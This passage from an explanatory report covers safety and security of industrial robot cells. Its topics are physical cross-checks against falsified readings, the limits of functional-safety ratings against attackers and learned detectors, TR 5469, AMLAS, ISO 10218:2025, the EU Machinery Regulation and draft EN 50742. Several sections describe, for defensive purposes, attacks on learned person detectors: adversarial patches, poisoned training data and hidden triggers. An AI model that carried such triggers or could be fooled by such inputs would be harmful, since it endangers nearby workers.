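Factories already use machine learning to inspect parts like these. *Reducing defect rates in smart manufacturing processes* (2026) compares models for detecting defects in tow hooks, the fittings that let one vehicle pull another. According to the paper, a defective hook can be a safety hazard, so a missed defect is more serious than a cosmetic flaw.

### Checks outside the attacker's reach

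The most dependable check is a measurement that doesn't pass through the robot's computer. A technician with a separate torque wrench can find an under-tightened screw even if the robot's records show the correct torque. A second camera is less useful. *VitaTouch* (2026), which combines vision with touch sensing, explains that camera inspection struggles with glare, hidden surfaces and defects in physical properties that don't affect a part's appearance. Touch sensors could help, but an attacker may be able to falsify their readings too if they are mounted on the compromised robot.

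Traceability limits the damage after someone finds a problem. The factory links each part's serial number to the time of production, the robot, and the versions of the program and model the robot was running. In the screw example, the factory could then recall 2,200 parts from one cell. Without those records, it might have to recall a month's output, which is 38,400 parts if the cell runs 16 hours a day for 20 days. The records must be stored on a system that an intruder in the cell can't alter.

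Engineers can also compare the robot's readings with a physical model. As a screw tightens, the torque rises with the angle of rotation, and the motor draws more current. An attacker who falsifies the torque reading therefore has to make the angle and current match. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) cites earlier research showing that realistic manipulation has to obey the physical constraints of the process. It also cites a study in which attackers misled learned detectors while controlling only some of the variables, and it warns that good results on clean data are not evidence of robustness. At least one reading should therefore come from a sensor that the attacker can't reach, such as a separate meter on the screwdriver's power cable.

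Accurate sensor readings can agree with one another even when the part is wrong. If an attacker changes the target torque in the robot's program to 15 newton-metres, the robot will tighten the screw to that value, and the torque, angle and current will all fit the physical model. Engineers therefore have to compare the measured torque with the value on the original drawing.

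## Why do safety integrity levels not cover attackers or learned behaviour?

Performance level d allows a safety function at most one dangerous failure per million hours. This limit covers failures caused by components that wear out or break, but not those caused by an intruder who rewrites the safety settings or a learned detector that mistakes a crouching worker for a box.

### The two kinds of fault that the standards assume

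IEC 61508 is the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems. IEC 62061 applies that standard's approach to machinery, and ISO 13849-1 uses a different method to assign comparable grades. All three address two kinds of fault.

Random hardware faults come from wear and breakage, such as a relay contact that welds shut. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but a manufacturer can count the failures among thousands of relays and calculate a failure rate. The bracket cell's figure of 4 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour is a sum of such rates. The calculation assumes that failures occur at random and at a roughly constant rate.

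Systematic faults are mistakes in the design, the software or the instructions. If a programmer types "greater than" instead of "less than", every copy of the program has the mistake and fails in the same way under the same conditions, even if the hardware is replaced. Software doesn't wear out, so the standards don't calculate a failure rate for it. Instead, they control systematic faults through disciplined development. Engineers write down each requirement, trace it to the code that meets it, review and test that code, and record every change, with stricter methods for higher grades.

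A PL d rating therefore combines a calculated failure rate for the hardware with a judgement that the engineers worked carefully enough. The hardware failure rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ does not include software bugs.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, explains that the field first focused on random hardware failures, then turned to systematic failures as software took over safety functions. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces the report unchanged.

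An attack doesn't fit either category well. Attackers often exploit a systematic fault, such as a flaw in the login software, and careful development makes such faults rarer. But an attacker can search for an unusual combination of inputs that triggers a bug and supply it on purpose, even if that combination might never come up in ordinary use.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 calls for designers to analyse security threats if malicious or unauthorised action is reasonably foreseeable, but the result doesn't enter the failure rate. The draft standard EN 50742 addresses this gap for machinery, and *Converging Safety and Security* (2026) describes the draft as a safety-specific extension of general security requirements.

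### Two channels that fail together

Suppose each of the two channels in a PL d safety function has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unable to act when a worker steps towards the arm. If the channels fail independently, the chance that neither can act is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

Real channels are never fully independent. A power surge or an overheated cabinet can disable both at once, which is called a common-cause failure. IEC 62061 accounts for this with a factor, β, the share of failures that affect both channels. If β is 2%, the chance that both fail rises to about 21 in a million (0.02 × 0.001, plus the small chance of two separate failures). ISO 13849-1 instead uses a checklist that awards points for measures such as separating the wiring, using different technologies in the two channels, and protecting against electrical interference.

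These measures deal with heat, voltage and design mistakes. They don't help if someone has changed a file from which both channels read their speed limit, because the channels will both then use the wrong limit.

If the file has a one in 10,000 chance of being compromised when the worker steps in, the overall chance of failure is about 101 in a million, and the file accounts for 100 of those 101. Making each channel ten times more reliable would reduce the total only to about 100 in a million.

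Comparing redundant channels can still expose an attack if the attacker changes only one channel or changes both inconsistently. In the Triton attack, the plant shut down because its redundant processors disagreed.

Two learned detectors may share a weakness to attack, even if they have different designs and training data. TR 5469 warns that inputs crafted to fool one model generally work on other designs too, and that combining several models doesn't always protect against attack. Huang and colleagues' *ANNIE*, however, reports experiments in which changes calculated on a substitute model did no better than random ones. An integrator can't assume either result for a particular pair of detectors without testing them together.

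### Putting an attack into failures per hour

Attacks and hardware faults can be compared by expressing both as hourly rates. Suppose attackers disable a safety function once in every 100 robot-years. A year has 8,760 hours, so the rate is 1 ÷ 876,000, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. This exceeds the PL d ceiling of 10⁻⁶ per hour even before hardware failures are counted.

For the bracket cell, the total would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and attacks would account for roughly three-quarters of it. Buying better hardware that cut the hardware rate tenfold, from 4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4 × 10⁻⁸, would reduce the total by only 23%. To keep the total within PL d with the existing hardware, disabling attacks would have to occur less than once in about 190 robot-years.

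The answer depends almost entirely on the assumed frequency.

| One disabling compromise per | Rate per hour | Band that the attack rate alone falls in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 robot-years | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | PL a |
| 100 robot-years | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | PL c |
| 1,000 robot-years | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | PL d |
| 10,000 robot-years | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | PL e |

One in 100 a year looks far too high as an average for today's factories. At that rate, the roughly 64,500 cobots installed in 2024 would alone suffer about 645 disabling compromises a year, probably far more than under-reporting could hide. A cell with an unpatched controller on an open network could still face a much higher rate.

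A more basic objection is that nobody can estimate the probability of an attack. A relay's failure rate next year will resemble its rate this year, because the physics of wear doesn't change. An attacker's behaviour depends on what they want, what they know and how well the target is defended. After Universal Robots disclosed the PolyScope 5 flaw in May 2026, many more people knew how to look for a way into cobots running the old software, though the cobots themselves hadn't changed. Past attack frequencies are a poor guide to the period after such a disclosure. The security levels in IEC 62443 avoid this problem because they don't use rates.

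An average rate also does not show how attacks are distributed. Among 1,000 robots, one compromise per 100 robot-years could mean ten separate incidents a year, or one bad update that disables all 1,000 once a century. The owner would need very different precautions in each case.

On this view, these calculations do harm because they make a guess look like a measured failure rate. A supplier could assume one attack per 10,000 robot-years, add it to the hardware figure and claim that the cell still meets PL d, and nobody could prove the supplier wrong.

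That objection is convincing against any claim that a cell has a known attack rate, but weaker against using the arithmetic to show what a claim implies. An owner who says that a PL d rating covers attackers implies that disabling attacks on this cell happen less than about once every 190 robot-years, and would struggle to produce evidence for it.

### No specification to check a learned component against

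The other half of the scheme is a disciplined development process that limits systematic faults, and it is hard to apply to learned components. The process starts from a specification. For a laser scanner, an engineer can write "stop the arm if anything interrupts the beam within 1.4 metres", find the lines of code that implement this rule, and test them with an object at 1.39 metres and another at 1.41.

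An engineer can write a similar sentence for a learned detector, such as "stop the arm if a person is within 1.4 metres". But nobody can write down which patterns of pixels count as a person in every posture, outfit and lighting condition. The training images take the place of that detail, so if the detector misses someone kneeling behind a trolley, no line of code is wrong. According to TR 5469, the information is implicit in the collection of data, so there are no individual statements to trace.

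Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that following the development techniques in IEC 61508 exactly won't adequately eliminate failures in a learned model, because the model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. She adds that the techniques also fall short for the most complex conventional software, so the difference is partly one of degree.

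Faults are also harder to fix in a learned model. In conventional safety software, engineers usually design each protective measure so that it doesn't interfere with the others, and they can test it separately. If they retrain a learned model with added pictures of kneeling workers, it may find kneeling workers more reliably but become worse at finding people partly hidden by a door. The engineers can't tell in advance whether this will happen, so they have to repeat all the tests.

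Conventional tests also follow the structure of the program, which roughly matches the structure of the problem. A neural network has no branch for "person kneeling" that a tester could run. TR 5469 concludes that many established test methods, including those in the safety standards, become inefficient or don't work.

A model that was right when the factory installed it can also become wrong later. In one of the report's examples, which resembles a robot cell, a model uses distance-sensor readings to judge how near an operator may safely come. Someone then increases the machine's speed, which the model doesn't take into account. The sensor and the model work as before, but the distance the model accepts is now too short. An intruder who raised the speed would create the same hazard without changing the model.

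These difficulties explain why the older standards restricted AI or left it out. IEC 61508-3, which covers software, advises against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above. According to TR 5469, mature functional safety standards generally don't cover AI, and some forbid it.

### Why testing can't replace the specification

If nobody can check a model against a specification, engineers might instead run it and count its failures. Showing that it fails as rarely as a safety function requires takes a very long time.

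If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, the tester needs a run long enough that a system exactly at λ would get through it without a failure only 5% of the time:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, and therefore T = ln(20) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

For the PL d ceiling of one failure per million hours, T is about 3 million hours, or roughly 340 years of one robot running day and night without a dangerous failure. A single dangerous failure would raise T to about 4.7 million hours.

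A thousand robots running 4,000 hours a year could accumulate 3 million hours in nine months. That is feasible for a large manufacturer, but the robots would all need the same model and similar cameras, lighting and tasks. Retraining produces a new model, so the count should restart unless someone can show that the old results still apply. Hours with nobody near the arm add little evidence, since they hardly test a person detector. Workers would also need other protection during the nine months.

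Typical model accuracy falls far short of what these rates require. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, gives 80–99% as the typical target for AI models, compared with tolerable rates of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour at SIL 3. Accuracy is measured per decision and the safety target per hour, so converting between them in a robot cell depends on how often people come near. If ten people approach in an hour and the detector misses 1% of them, it fails 0.1 times an hour, which is 100,000 times the PL d ceiling.

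Checking several images in a row could help, but usually by less than it would if the misses were independent. With independent misses, a detector that misses a person in 1% of single images would miss three in a row only once in a million. But whatever made the detector miss the kneeling worker in one image is probably still there a tenth of a second later. The calculation for two channels that share a file also wrongly assumes independence.

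Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a simulated arm that learned by trial and error to move a workpiece while a worker entered its space in different ways. The institute says this kind of training can't guarantee safe output, so it surrounded the learned policy with protective checks and ran 10,000 test scenarios. Each check raised the share of scenarios that ended safely, and all the checks together did better than any one alone.

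The article gives no safety rates. Even zero failures in 10,000 scenarios would show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If a worker entered the space once an hour, that upper bound would be 300 times the PL d ceiling. The result would also apply only to simulated workers, who may not move like real ones.

None of this testing covers inputs that an attacker chooses. Suppose a detector processes ten images a second for 3 million hours, or about 108 billion images, and one ordinary image in a trillion would make it miss a person. There is about a 90% chance that the test would include no such image, so the detector would probably pass. An attacker could still find one and show it to the camera, or use a hidden trigger that the testing missed in the same way.

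### The usage levels and technology classes of ISO/IEC TR 5469

TR 5469 offers a way to sort AI components on two scales before deciding what evidence they need. It is a technical report, so it gives guidance and sets no requirements. One scale, the usage level, describes how close the AI is to a safety function. The examples in this table apply the usage levels to a robot cell.

| Usage level | Where the AI is used | Example in a robot cell |
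|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | A learned person detector that replaces the laser scanner |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, but without making automatic decisions | A model that looks for signs of wear in the scanner |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can then decide automatically | A model that generates the stopping logic |
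| B2 | Only in development, with no automatic decision-making | A model that suggests test cases for the stopping logic |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A detector that slows the arm early, with the scanner still in place |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it has no effect | An inspection model on an isolated computer |

A learned motion policy will often belong in level C, although it isn't part of any safety function. The report's example of an indirect effect is an AI technique that changes how often the safety system has to act. If a policy keeps swinging the arm towards people, the scanner has to stop the arm more often, and a scanner fault would matter each time.

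The technology class describes how well engineers can assess the AI itself. They can develop and review a Class I component entirely under existing safety standards. Those standards only partly cover a Class II component, but engineers can identify extra requirements and tests to cover the rest. For Class III, there is not yet a known set of methods that would reduce the risk enough. One component can span several classes. The C++ libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the deep-learning model itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

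The requirements for a component depend on both its class and its level. Existing standards apply to Class I at every level. A Class II component needs additional requirements suited to its level. The report offers no solution for Class III at levels A1 to C. At level D, even a Class III component is acceptable because the safety function doesn't depend on it. Level D is also the only level at which the model may keep learning during operation.

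Under the scheme, the integrator has to show that the detector replacing the scanner uses a Class II model rather than a Class III one. This means choosing the properties that matter, such as finding people in poor light, setting acceptance criteria for each, and collecting evidence from the data, the training and the finished system. The report gives no formula for converting this evidence into PL d. Keeping the scanner and moving the detector to level C is clearly easier.

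### How far TR 5469 deals with attackers

TR 5469 distinguishes two kinds of malicious input. Some inputs break the software, for example by overflowing a block of memory, and ordinary security standards such as IEC 62443 deal with those. Others leave the software running normally but make the model compute the wrong answer. Existing standards and good practice for conventional systems are not enough to deal with this second kind, according to the report.

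The report lists possible defences and their limits. Engineers can train a model on crafted inputs, try to clean images before the model receives them, or add random changes to disrupt a carefully calculated pattern. The report cites cases where cleaning methods failed and random changes were insufficient. It adds that the properties that make a model resist attack can conflict with those needed for functional safety, and leaves this trade-off to the people assessing the whole system.

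The report lets designers omit protection in some cases where the only possible victims are also the only possible attackers. A worker beside a cobot is rarely the person who altered its inputs, so few factory cells could use this exemption.

A note in the report limits its scope to keeping a system functionally safe in the presence of AI-specific threats and excludes how to control malicious action arising from a cybersecurity threat. *From bits to atoms* therefore overstates the case when it credits the report with formalising the convergence of safety and security. Security is one of the factors assessors should consider when they classify a component, but no level or class corresponds to a kind of attacker.

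This matters most for level D, which depends on separation. The report suggests a sandbox or a hypervisor, software that keeps programs on one computer apart. A barrier that reliably contains a faulty program may not contain an intruder looking for a weakness in it. An integrator who classifies a component as level D therefore also needs security evidence for the barrier.

### ISO/IEC TS 22440, the unfinished successor

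ISO and IEC are turning the guidance into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside the existing functional safety standards. It will cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Part 3 will contain worked examples.

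Part 1 was registered in May 2024, according to an early project record, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. ISO/IEC's later record shows that the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. A draft at that stage normally needs at least one more vote before publication. In August 2026 the British standards body BSI still listed TR 5469, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), as current. An integrator designing a cell in late 2026 should therefore expect to work from the 2024 report and drafts, not a complete published series.

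According to BSI, a joint working group from the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC committee on functional safety is writing the specification. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers complained of people who put data into a system and cheer if it behaves nicely. The contributor wanted AI developers to manage requirements and configurations properly and to prove that their concept is valid, and described this as the group's direction before its October 2025 meeting in Sydney.

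The proposed scope of Part 3 includes general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. Because Part 3 is a volume of examples, these would be much weaker than a requirement in Part 1, and the published summary of Part 1 doesn't mention security. The final text could still add more.

### AMLAS and the argument for one component

TR 5469 helps an integrator decide how much scrutiny a learned component needs, and AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) explains how to build an assurance case for that component. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS as free guidance in 2021.

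The method has six stages. For a detector that measures the distance to a worker, they would run roughly as follows:

1. The team states what the detector has to do in this cell, under what conditions, and which hazard a missed person would cause.
2. It turns the safety requirement into measurable targets for the model, such as the largest permitted error in distance and the range of lighting in which the target applies.
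3. It specifies and collects the data, checking that the images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Some images stay hidden from the developers for later tests.
4. It trains the model and records why it chose that design.
5. It verifies the model against the targets, using the images the developers haven't seen.
6. It installs the model in the cell, tests the two together, and plans for wrong outputs and for conditions outside the stated range.

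Each stage adds part of the argument, so a reviewer can find the weak point. If the detector performs well in testing but nobody photographed workers in winter coats, the weak point is in the third stage. The stages replace part of the traceability that a learned component lacks, though they link a requirement to data and test results instead of to lines of code.

A complete AMLAS safety case may persuade a reviewer that the team was thorough, much as disciplined development does for conventional software, but it doesn't establish a rate of fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

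None of the six stages includes an analysis of attackers. The targets can include robustness, and a team could add a requirement that the detector withstand printed patches, but whether it does so depends on the team's judgement and the hazards passed down from the wider safety process. Hidden test images are a good way to detect that a developer has tuned the model too closely to the training data, but a poor way to detect poisoned data, since they are unlikely to contain the trigger.

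## What do machinery standards and laws require against tampering?

From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation will expressly require manufacturers to protect robot cells against tampering. As of December 2026, the Machinery Directive of 2006 still applies, and it has no such express requirement. Two standards describe how to provide that protection. ISO 10218:2025 is available but voluntary, and EN 50742 was still a final draft in early October 2026. Two wider EU laws, the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act, also affect robots, mostly from later dates.

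| Rule | Whom it addresses | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Robot makers (Part 1) and integrators (Part 2) | Published and voluntary |
| Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC | Makers of machinery for the EU market, including integrators | Binding until 19 January 2027, with no express duty on tampering |
| Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | The same firms | Binding on machinery that they place on the market from 20 January 2027 |
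| EN 50742 | The same firms | Final draft, in the formal vote in early October |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) 2024/2847 | Makers of products with digital elements | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act (EU) 2024/1689 | Makers of AI-based safety components | For machinery, mostly awaiting additions to the Machinery Regulation |

### The cybersecurity clauses of ISO 10218:2025

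The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 did not mention cybersecurity. Clause 5.1.16 in Part 1 of the new edition requires the robot's manufacturer to assess cyber threats. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the clause also covers secure communication interfaces, user authentication and encrypted protocols if the assessment shows that a threat could lead to a risk.

That condition depends heavily on the manufacturer's own judgement. A manufacturer that expects every robot to sit behind a company firewall could conclude that little more protection is necessary, while another following the same clause could add much more because it expects intruders inside the plant network.

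Clause 5.3.5 requires the manufacturer to provide a way to verify the stored settings of safety functions, such as a speed limit or a braking distance, for example by generating a checksum and an identifier for each configuration. An integrator can then find a mistyped value or a setting that somebody forgot to restore. A plain checksum gives much less protection against an intruder, as IOActive's 2017 attack showed.

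Clause 5.3.6 covers messages between safety components. It sorts networks into three categories taken from IEC 62280, a railway standard. Category 1 is a closed network with known participants. In category 2, the participants may change, but the designer can rule out unauthorised access. In category 3, the designer has to expect unauthorised access. The manufacturer needs countermeasures against corrupted, delayed and masked messages. A masked message comes from another source but appears to be a genuine safety message.

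Part 2 places similar duties on the integrator. Clause 5.2.16 requires a threat assessment and measures against unauthorised access to the controls, 5.5.5 requires protection of the safety settings against unauthorised change, and 5.5.9 covers communication. Hartmann and colleagues also describe clauses that set conditions for activating remote control and rules on priority for local control. In the bracket cell, these should prevent an engineer in another city from starting the arm remotely while a technician works at the pendant. A cableless pendant must pair with one identified robot and detect a lost signal.

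Both parts require the supplier to pass on security information. The robot's handbook must describe the functions that prevent unauthorised access and the organisational measures they depend on. The integrator's handbook must cover items such as firewalls and recovery plans, and explain how the user should keep the cell secure, including by installing updates. A small company that bought a cobot because it has no engineers may find these instructions the hardest part to act on.

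As Hartmann and colleagues describe them, these clauses set no graded security target comparable to PL d. An earlier document, IEC TR 63069, gives guidance on applying the functional safety standard IEC 61508 and the security series IEC 62443 to the same system. Another earlier document, IEC TS 63074, explains how threats and vulnerabilities can affect a machine's safety-related control system.

EU law does not require anyone to follow ISO 10218:2025. The standard's European annex maps its clauses to the requirements of the old Machinery Directive, which has no equivalent of the new Machinery Regulation's rules on corruption. Following the standard helps a manufacturer prepare for the regulation, but the manufacturer cannot assume that it has met the regulation's tampering requirements.

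### What the Machinery Regulation makes compulsory

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies directly in every member state. Its start date was originally 14 January 2027, but a correction moved it to 20 January, according to IBF Solutions, a firm that sells software for CE marking. The date applies to each machine rather than each model, so a cobot cell that its maker first sells in February 2027 has to meet the new rules even if the design dates from 2024.

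The main duties fall on the manufacturer, which the regulation defines broadly. The term includes an integrator that builds the bracket cell and sells it under its own name, and a factory that builds a cell for its own use. Machinery specially designed for research and used temporarily in a laboratory is exempt, which would cover many of the rigs for testing learned motion policies.

Annex III of the regulation contains the essential health and safety requirements. Under point 1.1.9, "Protection against corruption", connecting another device to the machine, on site or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. Hardware that carries signals or data and gives access to that software needs the same protection.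 The machine must also be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely.

Point 1.1.9 also requires the machine to collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and of any change to the software or its configuration. If somebody raises the bracket cell's contact speed limit from 0.54 m/s to 1.5 m/s, the cell must record the change whether a technician or an intruder made it. The record could help investigators trace ordinary mistakes as well as attacks.

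Point 1.2.1 requires control systems, where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, to withstand external influences, including reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither an operator nor the machine itself may then change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after the sale must cover five years, so that a national authority can ask for it.

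The words "adequately", "where appropriate" and "reasonably foreseeable" limit the duty to protection in proportion to the risk, and the manufacturer has to work out how much that is. Some summaries overstate this duty. *What the new cyber security regulations mean for OEMs*, Industrial Vehicle Technology International's report of a talk by Sylvie Mbayin of Danfoss Power Solutions, says manufacturers have to ensure that a cyberattack can never disable, bypass or manipulate a safety function, which no manufacturer could promise.

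More kinds of tampering will count as foreseeable over time. In 2015, a cobot maker could perhaps have argued that nobody would rewrite an arm's safety limits over a network. After the IOActive demonstration and the PolyScope 5 advisory, that argument would be hard to defend before an authority or a court.

The wording is harder to apply to attacks on learned components. A printed patch on the workbench alters no software, stored data or connection, so it is doubtful that it "corrupts" anything under point 1.1.9. Point 1.2.1 is broader and could cover the patch, which is an external influence that someone may have placed maliciously. Poisoned demonstrations are closer to the ordinary meaning of corrupted data, but the corruption may have happened at a supplier long before the machine existed. No court has yet ruled on whether these attacks are covered, but manufacturers would be prudent to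 assume that they are.

### Outside assessment of learned safety functions

Manufacturers assess most machinery themselves, including an ordinary cobot cell with a laser scanner. Annex I of the regulation lists exceptions, and the six categories in Part A always need third-party certification. Two of the six involve machine learning. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. The other covers machinery with such a system built in, but the requirement applies only to that system.

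For these categories the manufacturer needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The body can examine a sample of the design, check each machine, or approve and supervise the manufacturer's whole quality system.

Under Article 6, a category in Part A must present a serious potential risk and meet at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risk of a new technology. Learned safety functions meet both of these conditions. But the notified body will then have no settled standard to apply, because the successor to TR 5469 is unfinished.

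The definitions in Article 3 of the regulation do not include "self-evolving". A person detector that keeps adjusting its weights while it runs is clearly self-evolving, but most detectors in factories will have fixed weights once training ends. On a narrow reading, these detectors are not self-evolving, so the integrator could assess them without outside help. On a broader reading, any model that learned its behaviour from data is self-evolving, even if it has stopped learning.

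The broader reading better fits the rule's purpose. The rule requires an outside assessor because nobody can check the detector against a written specification, and freezing the weights doesn't change that. An integrator who replaces the laser scanner with a frozen detector should therefore ask a notified body or the national authority before relying on self-assessment.

Point 1.2.1 adds three requirements for self-evolving control systems that operate with some autonomy. The system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, it must record data on safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year, and it must allow the machine to be corrected at any time to keep it safe. The first requirement is the most relevant to a compromised motion policy, and an integrator could meet part of it with a safety-rated limit on where the arm may go.

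In the European Union, anyone who later makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part of the machine that it affects. Changes made by digital means can now qualify. A change qualifies only if the manufacturer did not foresee it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or new measures for stability or mechanical strength.

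Suppose the owner of the bracket cell doubles the arm's speed by editing a setting, and the cell then needs a second scanner that the safety controller must be reprogrammed to read. If the integrator had not planned for the change, the owner has made a substantial modification. A new task program that raises the risk, for example by bringing the arm closer to someone's face, would not meet the definition if it needs no new protective device.

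### How EN 50742 grades protection

CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, circulated *Safety of machinery* (2025), the draft of EN 50742, for comment in December 2025. The draft covers both accidental and malicious corruption, from a machine's development to its decommissioning. According to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *Safety of machinery* (2026), the draft addresses the legal requirements in point 1.1.9 of Annex III and in the parts of point 1.2.1 on external influences and logs.

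IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* describes the method in three steps. First, the manufacturer lists the assets whose alteration would affect a safety function. For the stop on approach in the bracket cell, these include the scanner's protective zone, the stored braking distance, the safety controller's software and the link between the scanner and the controller. The list also includes ways to access these assets, such as the pendant, the USB port and the integrator's remote login.

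Second, the manufacturer works out which threats could reach those assets. An annex to the draft has tables for rating how exposed the machine is, how capable an attacker might be and how long the window of opportunity lasts. Together these ratings give the attack potential. An always-on remote login gives an attacker a longer window than one a technician enables for an hour with a key switch.

Third, the manufacturer uses the attack potential to assign a safety-related security level (SRSL) to each safety function. The descriptions in this table come from *Converging Safety and Security*, by Henry Beuster, Thomas Doebbert and Gerd Scholl. The examples apply them to the bracket cell.

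| Level | What the protection has to withstand | Typical measures | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRSL 0 | Nothing specific, because the function is isolated or corruption would not affect safety | None | An emergency stop wired directly to the motor supply |
| SRSL 1 | Accidental or low-effort interference | Basic integrity checks and controlled access | Scanner settings that a technician can change only at the cell |
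| SRSL 2 | Deliberate manipulation by a moderately capable attacker | Authenticated access, protected data and messages, a record of changes | The same settings when the cell is on the plant network |
| SRSL 3 | A sophisticated attacker on a highly connected machine | Several layers of defence, strong cryptography and monitoring | The same settings when outside firms can reach them remotely |

IBF Solutions also describes levels 0 to 3 and links SRSL 3 to a significant or critical attack potential. Beuster and colleagues mention a possible additional level for extreme cases, but a manufacturer should plan for the four in the table.

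Each safety function gets its own level, so two functions in one cell can need different protection. But they may share a safety controller. If an intruder could alter the controller's software through a weakly protected function, the controller would need the protection that its most demanding function requires.

The draft avoids having to express attacks as failures per hour. Its introduction states that nobody can predict the probability of a malicious attempt, and that manufacturers can assess the risk only by its effect on functional safety. IBF Solutions' account is hard to reconcile with this, because the last step it describes weighs possible injury against the probability of a successful attack. The attack potential is better understood as a rating of how easy an attack would be than as a forecast of how often it will happen. The introduction also states that vulnerabilities cannot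 create new hazards, which a later section examines.

### Two ways to comply, and what to log

The draft lets manufacturers choose between two approaches. In Approach A, which suits firms that have not worked with IEC 62443, manufacturers carry out the threat analysis, assign the levels and apply the draft's own list of protective measures. Approach B suits firms that already use IEC 62443. They follow Part 4-1 for the development process, Part 3-3 for the system and Part 4-2 for components. IBF Solutions reports that the draft accepts this as equivalent.

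Approach B would seem natural for Universal Robots, which already holds a Part 4-1 certificate. But the company's target for PolyScope X, security level 1, covers only casual or accidental misuse. An integrator whose threat analysis includes a deliberate attacker would need further protection around the arm, such as a firewall and a key switch that blocks changes to the safety settings.

The protective measures are familiar to security engineers. Manufacturers should switch off unused ports and services, require strong authentication for changes to safety settings, and use cryptography to detect altered messages. Secure boot, in which the machine starts only software with the manufacturer's digital signature, blocks tampered firmware but would not block a poisoned detector that the manufacturer had signed without knowing it was poisoned.

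If the safety control system detects altered data, the machine must go into a safe state, which for the bracket cell normally means stopping. This protects the worker, but an attacker who can disturb the messages could cause repeated false stops, which tempt people to bypass a safeguard, so the plant also needs a quick way to find the source of the disturbance.

The logging rules are meant to produce records that outsiders can use, so the manufacturer must explain how to open and interpret the log. If the log uses a binary format, the documentation must be good enough for another firm to write a converter. An annex suggests common formats such as Syslog. Where digital recording isn't reasonably possible, physical evidence such as a broken seal is acceptable. CENELEC also includes clauses on how long to store the evidence and how to protect it.

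More than half of the December draft is a single annex of worked examples in threat modelling. According to IBF Solutions, the examples are a packaging machine and a radio-controlled loading crane, with others in preparation. A robot integrator therefore has to adapt the method from machines with quite different hazards.

### The vote and the gaps in the draft

National committees had until 27 February 2026 to comment on the draft. On 5 October, IBF Solutions reported that CENELEC had revised it in response and sent the final draft to national standards bodies for the formal vote. IBF reported no voting result. The revision may have changed details of the December text, so a manufacturer should check its threat analysis against the final version.

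If the vote succeeds, CENELEC can finalise and publish the standard. If it fails, the committee may recommend what to do next, but CENELEC's Technical Board decides, according to CENELEC's *Formal Vote*. The December draft proposed giving national bodies up to 12 months to adopt the standard once it becomes available, so some countries could still lack a national version well after the Machinery Regulation takes effect.

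If the European Commission cites EN 50742 in the EU's Official Journal, machines that meet the standard will benefit from a presumption of conformity. Authorities will then presume that these machines meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Publication alone would not have this effect. Until the standard is cited, manufacturers can use it as guidance but have to show for themselves that their protection is adequate. The legal duty starts on 20 January 2027, whether or not the standard has been cited by then.

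The draft standard covers a machine's interface to an external service but not the service itself, and this gap matters for cobots. If the bracket cell sends camera images to a person detector on a cloud server, the manufacturer has to protect the cell's end of the connection, but the standard doesn't cover the server's security. A compromised server could send well-formed, correctly signed messages that report the worker as half a metre farther away than they are.

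The draft also does not address the role of the user. The factory using the machine decides whether to install updates, who knows the passwords and whether a firewall separates the office from the production line. A manufacturer can follow the draft fully and still depend on the user to set a key switch correctly, which the plant in the Triton attack had not done.

The draft excludes machinery installed before the standard is published. The millions of robots already in factories depend on network protections like those Universal Robots recommends for its older arms, and on employers' general duty to provide safe equipment.

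### What cryptography costs a safety link

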